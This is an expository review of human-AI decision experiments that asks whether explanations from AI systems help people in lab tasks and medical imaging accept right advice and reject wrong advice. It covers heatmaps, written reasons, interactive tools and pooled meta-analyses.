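Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations that people could compare with the underlying documents. The study is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use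 the verdict or do more research.

All participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Display | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap (points) | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
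| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People who read explanations opened fewer documents but did about as well, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents adequately. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though, because the uncertainty on each difference between gaps is about 11 points either way, by the same rough calculation as for the cars.

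Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence readily available. That would explain why their result differs from Kim and colleagues' result with chatbot answers, where explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers and most people never opened a source. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The documents were in the same window instead of behind links.

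But every group had the documents, so the study can't show that the documents prevented overreliance. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than in the car experiment, because participants only had to ask for more research, without committing to the opposite answer.

### Easy biographies and hard mazes

In the maze experiments, explanations made no detectable difference on easy mazes but a large difference on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they asked 200 people to read short biographies and say whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that counted most for and against that suggestion.

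The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 84% agree scores 0.2, and one on which 52% agree scores 0.6.

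Highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose and may have reversed on the hardest. The statistical support is weak, because although the overall trend was significant (p = .039), separate tests on the easy, medium and hard biographies found no significant effect of highlighting. The researchers also analysed only cases in which the AI was wrong, so the results don't show whether highlighting helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones or just made them more likely to reject any suggestion.

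The account that Vasconcelos and colleagues based on the cost of checking can fit both patterns, but only if it also considers how much checking improves the answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 points and that accepting the AI's suggestion is right 75% of the time. With invented figures for effort, the four cases might look like this:

| Task | Accuracy after checking | Value of checking | Effort without explanation | Effort with explanation | Who checks? |
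|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 100% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Everyone |
| Hard maze | 100% | 2.5 | 6 | 0.5 | Only people with explanations |
| Easy biography | 95% | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Only people with explanations |
| Hard biography | 80% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No one |

Even a careful reader of a hard biography may be unable to tell whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. Highlighting can reduce the amount of reading, but it can't make checking the occupation worthwhile if the reader still couldn't tell which is right.

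People also defer more when they are unsure. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident.

This reconciliation works only if highlighting saves a worthwhile amount of effort on the easy biographies, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues timed 47 people on the same kind of task and found no significant difference in speed with and without highlighting. Time is only a rough measure of effort, though, and people may have spent any time they saved on reading more carefully. For now, the effort of checking explains the maze results well. The results on hard biographies make sense if we add that checking achieves little there, but the benefit on easy ones is still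 unexplained and may not be real.

### Do long experiments make people careless?

The timing experiment mainly tested another objection, that researchers cause overreliance by giving people long, tedious series of tasks. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had participants judge 50 reviews in a row, though few loan officers value 50 houses in one sitting.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues divided 50 biographies into ten blocks of five, with one wrong suggestion per block, to track overreliance over time. Some participants did all the blocks in one session. Others received each block at least an hour after finishing the previous one.

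In most conditions, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, and people spent less and less time on each biography, which looks like growing carelessness. But breaking the work into short sessions did not clearly help, and by one analysis people with short sessions over-relied more. The only group whose overreliance didn't rise had short sessions and no explanations. These results are uncertain because each condition had only about a dozen people. Participants also complained that ten sessions were annoying, so the short sessions may not have given them the rest the researchers intended.

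Carelessness doesn't explain why the results on explanations conflict, though it probably inflates overreliance in long experiments. People who have stopped paying attention should ignore explanations, so their results should be similar whichever display they see, and errors should be no more convincing when explained. The results also conflict among short experiments, such as Kim's (eight questions), Warren's (eight claims) and Cohen's (ten law questions).

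### The pooled evidence

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues pooled 44 studies from nine papers. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that explanations were more effective with text than with tables of data.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no detectable difference to this gap.

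That average may hide an effect of feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and split the studies by whether participants were told the right answer after each case. The table compares the human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

| Studies with explanations | Results pooled | Team's advantage (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
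|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no such difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use explanations well once they have learned when to trust the AI. The book-review result from Bansal and colleagues fits this idea, since their participants had such feedback.

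But only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none assigned it at random. Researchers may have offered feedback mainly for tasks that were easy to learn. Feedback is also slow in much real work. A bank may not learn for years whether a valuation was too high, and by then the loan officer has probably forgotten the explanation.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and can make it worse by reinforcing trust when the AI is wrong. This is a narrative review with no pooled estimate, and the number of participants makes it look stronger than it is. About 9,000 of them were in a single study of AI recommendations for identifying aircraft, which concerned people's knowledge of AI. The search also required terms such as "automation bias" or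 "over-reliance", which favours studies designed to look for those problems, and it excluded conference papers, which make up much of this field's published work.

Romeo and Conti report that the studies most often measured agreement with wrong recommendations. This measure can show that people accept more wrong recommendations, but not whether they also accept more right ones.

The newest synthesis looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). Human-AI teams still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

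The link with explanations comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways. Explanations could also produce this link by persuading people to follow the AI, since deferring to a more accurate AI improves people's results. In the studies that tested the AI by itself, people gained more from its help when it was better at the task than they were.

The same problem limits all the pooled estimates, since they combine overall performance instead of separate rates for right and wrong advice. They are good reason to doubt that adding an explanation is enough to make a team better than its stronger member, but much weaker evidence on whether explanations improve people's judgement, persuade them, or do both.

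### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would measure how an explanation changes the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Unlike in the puzzle experiment, everyone would see the same cases and AI answers. Researchers would randomly assign people to different explanations. Half the answers would be wrong, so an explanation that only made people accept more answers would not raise their accuracy.

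For each wrong answer, one version of the explanation would contain a mistake that a reader could find, and another would be equally fluent but have no visible mistake. Before the main experiment, a separate group would be timed searching for the mistakes, to measure how long checking takes. Some participants, chosen at random, would learn the right answer after each case.

If explanations help people check advice, people who see an explanation should accept wrong advice less often than people who see only the answer when the mistake is quick to find, and this benefit should shrink as mistakes take longer to find. If explanations mainly persuade, people who see them should accept wrong advice more often, even when the mistake is easy to find. If explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only when they also receive feedback, Berger and colleagues would be right that learning is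 what is missing.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. Detecting a five-point change in the gap from one display to another would take about 2,900 judgements of right advice and 2,900 of wrong advice per display. With 20 cases per person, that is roughly 290 people per display, and comparing the effect with and without feedback would take more people. The car experiment had 480 judgements of wrong advice with explanations and 480 without, so it could reliably detect only changes of about ten points or more.

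Planting mistakes in explanations would show whether readers can find them, but not how often real explanations contain flaws that readers could find. Another group should therefore see the model's unedited explanations. If people catch the planted mistakes but do no better with the unedited explanations, the problem is more with the explanations models write than with how people read them.

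## Do explanations protect professionals from wrong advice?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no training in what they were judging. Professionals such as radiologists should benefit more from explanations, because an explanation helps readers catch an error only if they can recognise the mistake in it. But many studies of professionals compare decisions made with explained advice to decisions made with no advice, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. More useful studies give everyone the same advice and add an explanation for only some participants.

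### How far bare advice can mislead

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with simulated AI suggestions for how to classify them. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often the radiologists would have been right without AI suggestions.

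A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without an AI's marks. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain under both conditions. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but experience also gave some protection in the mammogram study.

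Training people about AI may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. In one trial in Sánchez's review, a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy.

### Heatmaps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers from one shift at a Siemens electronics plant each checked 200 product images for defects such as missing components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI score from 0 (defective) to 100 (faultless). Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI located a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

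| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal and abnormal images, from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. But only the factory workers caught more of the AI's errors. The radiologists followed more right advice and apparently more wrong advice too, which looks more like persuasion than better judgment. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would help people overrule wrong advice in both settings.

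The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong about only roughly five of the 200 product images and five of the 50 X-rays. Many people saw each error, but one unusual image could still have strongly affected the results. The seven-point rise in how often radiologists followed wrong advice could also be chance, since the uncertainty is about eight points either way even if we treat every judgement as independent.

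The contrast may come from a difference between the tasks. When a heatmap highlights part of a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless product and see whether a component is missing, much like checking whether a line crosses a wall in a maze. A heatmap shortens a radiologist's search, but the radiologist still has to do the hard part, which is deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

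Two other studies of heatmaps found little benefit. In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. With heatmaps added, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement over predictions alone could be due to chance.

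*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes the other study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and these figures don't separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

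### A halving of errors among six radiologists

In 2026, Pesapane and colleagues published a mammogram experiment with results much more favourable to heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's recommendation, then with the recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

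When the AI's recommendation came first, radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a right answer to match the altered advice in 61 cases without heatmaps and 31 with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, following 41.7% of the altered advice without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced were wrong in about one in six altered cases.

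These results probably overstate the benefit of the heatmaps. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had already worked through the mammograms twice and gained more practice with the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart, which would have limited how well they remembered the mammograms but would not have removed the effect of practice.

The way the researchers created the errors may matter more. They changed the recommendation after the model had produced it. If they left the heatmap unchanged, the radiologists saw a wrong category beside evidence for the right one, and that mismatch could have helped them notice the error. When a model itself misreads a mammogram, the heatmap comes from the same misreading and may look consistent with the wrong answer.

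### Reasons for a prescription

Doctors often need advice on treatment, which they can't check by looking at a highlighted spot on an image. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 written cases and, depending on the case, received no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with a list of the factors that had most influenced it.

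On average, the explanations neither strengthened nor weakened the AI's influence on doctors. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and by 85 when it came with the list of factors. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the list. How useful doctors said the explanations were didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible.

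The experiment can't show whether the doctors should have changed their doses, because sepsis treatment has no agreed right dose. Nagendran and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used deliberately wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. In the other, explanations did not protect doctors from bad recommendations by a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs.

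*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed the same two drugs, saw an invented AI recommendation beside four explanations, and could then change their prescriptions.

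Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that doctors used the explanations to identify unsafe advice, though it doesn't rule that out. Fixations are also an imperfect measure of use, since a doctor might take in a chart at a glance.

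The doctors did reject some of the unsafe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the average differences were similar, at 155 millilitres an hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. These differences depend partly on how extreme the researchers made each recommendation, but an intensive-care doctor can recognise a wildly wrong vasopressor dose without an explanation.

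By the same reasoning as for the mazes and biographies, explanations should help experts most with errors they might overlook but would recognise if they looked in the right place, such as a missing component on a crowded circuit board. They should help less with a wildly wrong dose, which experts would notice anyway, or a faint shadow on an X-ray, which may be ambiguous even when pointed out.

### Shuffled reasons for sound advice

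A poor explanation can also do harm when the advice is good. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight doctors set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a list of factors behind it. Three specialists agreed on reference doses.

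| | Alone | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Close agreement with the specialists | not given | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation's contribution to accuracy, beyond that of the AI's dose, was not statistically significant. Its effect on confidence was clearer.

For ten more cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. A specialist checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The screen still showed the AI's original dose, and nobody told the doctors that anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for doctors with one to three years of experience.

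So the doctors were reading the explanations. If the mere presence of reasons had reassured them, as researchers have suggested for empty explanations, shuffling should have made no difference. But the advice was no worse than before, so the study did not test whether explanations protect against wrong doses. The result is closer to Fok and Weld's warning that a bad reason for a right answer may lead people to reject the answer. The benefit score used by He and colleagues also combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it after reading nonsense may have counted as worse off, although some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

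*Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined both kinds of mismatch between explanation and advice in clinical decision support with medical images. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. Inaccurate explanations hurt performance when the advice was right. Explanations helped when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong, so they protect people from wrong advice only if they get worse whenever the AI makes a mistake.

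The method that He and colleagues used may weaken that link. Their explanation is a simple formula fitted to the AI's behaviour, with penalties for anything that conflicts with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation wrongly listed this as a reason for a lower dose. The penalties changed it to a reason for a higher dose. Specialists judged 74.3% of items fully correct after such changes, up from 52.5%. But the changes affected only the explanation, not the AI. If the AI really had treated the rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the doctor could no longer see that.

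### Doctors and lay people reading the same kinds of explanation

The largest comparison of professionals with lay people is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors typed in diagnoses for a wide range of skin conditions. Each person saw 12 photographs. The AI's prediction appeared alone, with a heatmap, with similar images, or with a paragraph by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images.

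Among lay people, prose explanations had the familiar effect of making both right and wrong advice more influential. Right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with an explanation and 8.6 without one, while wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), written when the work appeared in Nature Medicine that August, adds that lay people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

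Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. Zewe writes in MIT's own account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "caught AI errors".

The figures don't establish that the doctors resisted wrong advice. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, copying every one of its errors could barely have lowered their accuracy. And because the task was open-ended, a doctor could replace one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis and score the same. To show resistance, the researchers would need to report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

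A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the doctors, is somewhat better evidence. The students were more likely than the doctors to be what Xu and colleagues call deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But low accuracy is also a problem for this label, because a doctor who ignored the AI but couldn't identify the disease would count as deferential.

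The bare prediction raised the doctors' accuracy most, by 25.8 points, and prose explanations raised it least, by 17.7, although the difference could be due to chance. When doctors saw the AI's output before making their own diagnosis, prose explanations increased the share of deferential doctors by 19 points, more than any other display. Cabitza (2023) found that showing the AI's output first led to more accurate diagnoses than asking for the human's answer first. Deference can coexist with better accuracy if the AI is usually right. Cabitza also reports that explanations sometimes had no effect or made diagnosis worse, and calls this the "white-box paradox".

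The format of an explanation seems to matter for specialists too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' explanations affect radiologists' diagnoses. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an account on the website HealthManagement, reports that radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the model more appropriately when it explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use themselves. This goes against the pattern suggested by the law-school questions, which people answered well when they saw an explanation of every option. The reason may be that a list of diagnoses names the alternatives without giving the reader a way to choose between them.

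Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations with sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Some sonographers did worse with explanations. Explanations raised confidence but did not significantly change reliance on the AI.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

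*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial, published in The Lancet Digital Health, in which visual annotations helped clinicians find bleeding in the brain. A preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), evidently describes the same trial. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees reviewed 50 head scans in three sessions, one with no AI, one with an AI's verdict, and one with a verdict and annotations on the scan. The AI was wrong 20% of the time.

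Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Yesil reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with annotations. But that figure compares correct, annotated advice with no AI at all, so part of the gain would have come from the AI's verdict rather than the annotations. The corresponding rates for the ten wrong verdicts would show whether the annotations also helped people catch errors.

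The finding that underreliance did more damage than overreliance depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 right verdicts and ten wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right advice gets four cases wrong, as many as a reader who accepts 40% of the wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance* also found that ignoring the AI was more common and did more harm than overrelying on it, in simulations with over 300 medical professionals across six kinds of diagnosis.

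### Simulated advice and tools in use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Dratsch, Jabbour, Pesapane and Nagendran's eye-tracking group invented or altered the advice so that participants would see enough errors to study. Senoner, Xu and Gaube tested people on images away from their usual work. Professionals may become suspicious if they see an error in every fifth case, but may stop looking for errors if they see only one a month. In practice, clinicians would also know the patient's history and could examine the patient or ask a colleague.

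In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women at real clinics had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. This is much stronger evidence that an AI tool can help than any of the experiments above. But the trial tested the tool together with a new way of working, and it can't show whether the explanations contributed anything or what radiologists did when the AI was wrong.

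Commercial tools often make the advice and the explanation hard to separate. Novak (2026) studied qER, which lists the abnormalities it detects on head scans and marks where they are. With qER, 30 readers in the British health service found 89.7% of critical abnormalities, compared with 82.8% without it, but the share of normal scans they correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Readers had either the marked scans or no AI, so the marks may have helped them find real abnormalities, persuaded them to accept false ones, or both.

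The insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. Doctors there see the recommended dose first and have to click a button to read the ten factors behind it. In the experiment, the explanations were part of the task, but on a busy ward some doctors will presumably never click to read them.

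## Do interaction and user corrections fix errors?

A loan officer can repair the bank's model only if the officer notices the fault and expresses the right correction, and training then turns that correction into a better model. In the CoExplain study, editing lowered accuracy on the AI's original data, but the study didn't show which step had failed. Other experiments have tested noticing, exploring and correcting separately.

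### Noticing a cue that nobody suspects

Suppose the bank adds a classifier that judges from photographs whether a house is in good condition. In the training data, the photographs of good houses all came from one estate agency, which stamps its logo in the corner. The model may learn to detect the logo, and it will seem accurate until the bank uses photographs from elsewhere.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models using X-rays and dog photographs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to clean images from other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

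When an image contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty models usually highlighted it. For hand X-rays, these heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

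The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw no explanation. Others saw heatmaps, concept scores, or the training images that most influenced the output. Concept scores estimate how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects a prediction. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

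| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't suspect the cue, and that only concept scores worked for those who did. The medians are slightly more encouraging. People given no warning or explanation gave both models a median rating of 4, while those shown heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty one a point lower. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is only uneasy about a model can't correct it. The officer has to be able to name the logo, and these ratings don't show how many people could have.

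*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". But an officer who has no sound copy of the model for comparison may not notice anything odd, even if the explanation contains a measurable trace of the cue.

### Seeing things that the explanation doesn't show

Users can also read too much into an explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about explanations of a credit decision. Four assumed that a feature attribution showed which way to change each feature. One saw three negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

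An attribution doesn't show how changing a feature would change the model's estimate. If it credits $25,000 to a garden, a larger garden might raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. An officer who misreads the attribution could easily write a rule to fix a fault the model doesn't have. Showing the interviewees several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help, because they tended to stick with whichever one they found most intuitive.

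A follow-up online experiment had 316 participants. Each saw either feature attributions or curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. They then answered ten questions. For six of these, the explanation did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had first practised with a chatbot, which was not available during the test.

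| Practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, attributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions about attributions also rose, from 67.6% with the explanation only to 80.4% with the full chatbot, so people didn't improve these scores just by answering "cannot tell" more often. People who used the best version still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The experiment tested only how well people read explanations, not whether they caught wrong outputs.

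### Exploring a system without changing it

Interactive explanations might help people find faults by letting them test their suspicions. The largest comparison with static explanations is *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), which had 1,296 crowd workers for each of three tasks. In two tasks, workers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and in the third they identified a person's profession from a short biography.

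Static explanations highlighted the important features. Interactive explanations also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. The interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance in any of the tasks, although people took about 12 minutes with them and 7 without. The experiment had 216 people in each group, enough to detect fairly small effects. But in the two tasks about defendants, people rated the AI's help as more useful when it was interactive.

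In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), 18 people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept a model's identification of a bird. In the interactive version, they could select the parts of the photograph the model should use and get a new prediction, but this did not change the model itself.

| | Static | Interactive |
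|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Right predictions accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Interaction may not have helped because people seem to have treated a stable answer as a sign of accuracy, an effect the averages don't show. When the model's first answer was wrong, users rejected it 52.6% of the time if it stayed the same after they redirected the model, and 65.4% of the time if it changed to the right species. Trusting a stable answer is reasonable when the model is right but misleading when it repeats a mistake. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of photographs may also have differed in difficulty.

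Results for conversation have looked worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and others could get the same explanations through a scripted chat or a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

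| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

People with the GPT-4 agent took nearly three times as long as those with only the advice and gave up far more of their correct answers. They were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the model. A fifth group had a scripted chat that steered them back to the features behind their own first answer, but kept only 26% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

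He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group with a static explanation, so it can't show whether exploring the explanations did more harm than reading them would have. The results suggest that a more fluent conversation can worsen overreliance, since people with the GPT-4 agent kept significantly fewer right answers than people with the dashboard.

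The most favourable result comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, in which Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students read the model's reasoning as ordinary text, while others stepped through the same reasoning as colour-coded text, lines of code or a diagram.

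| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on accuracy (first row) and beaten every group. Finding the wrong step (second row) is better evidence, because students can't do it just by being suspicious of every solution. The interactive versions also added colours and a summary of the problem, and students might have done as well with a static page that had both. The statistics need checking, since the paper reports the same test result for accuracy, finding the wrong step and speed.

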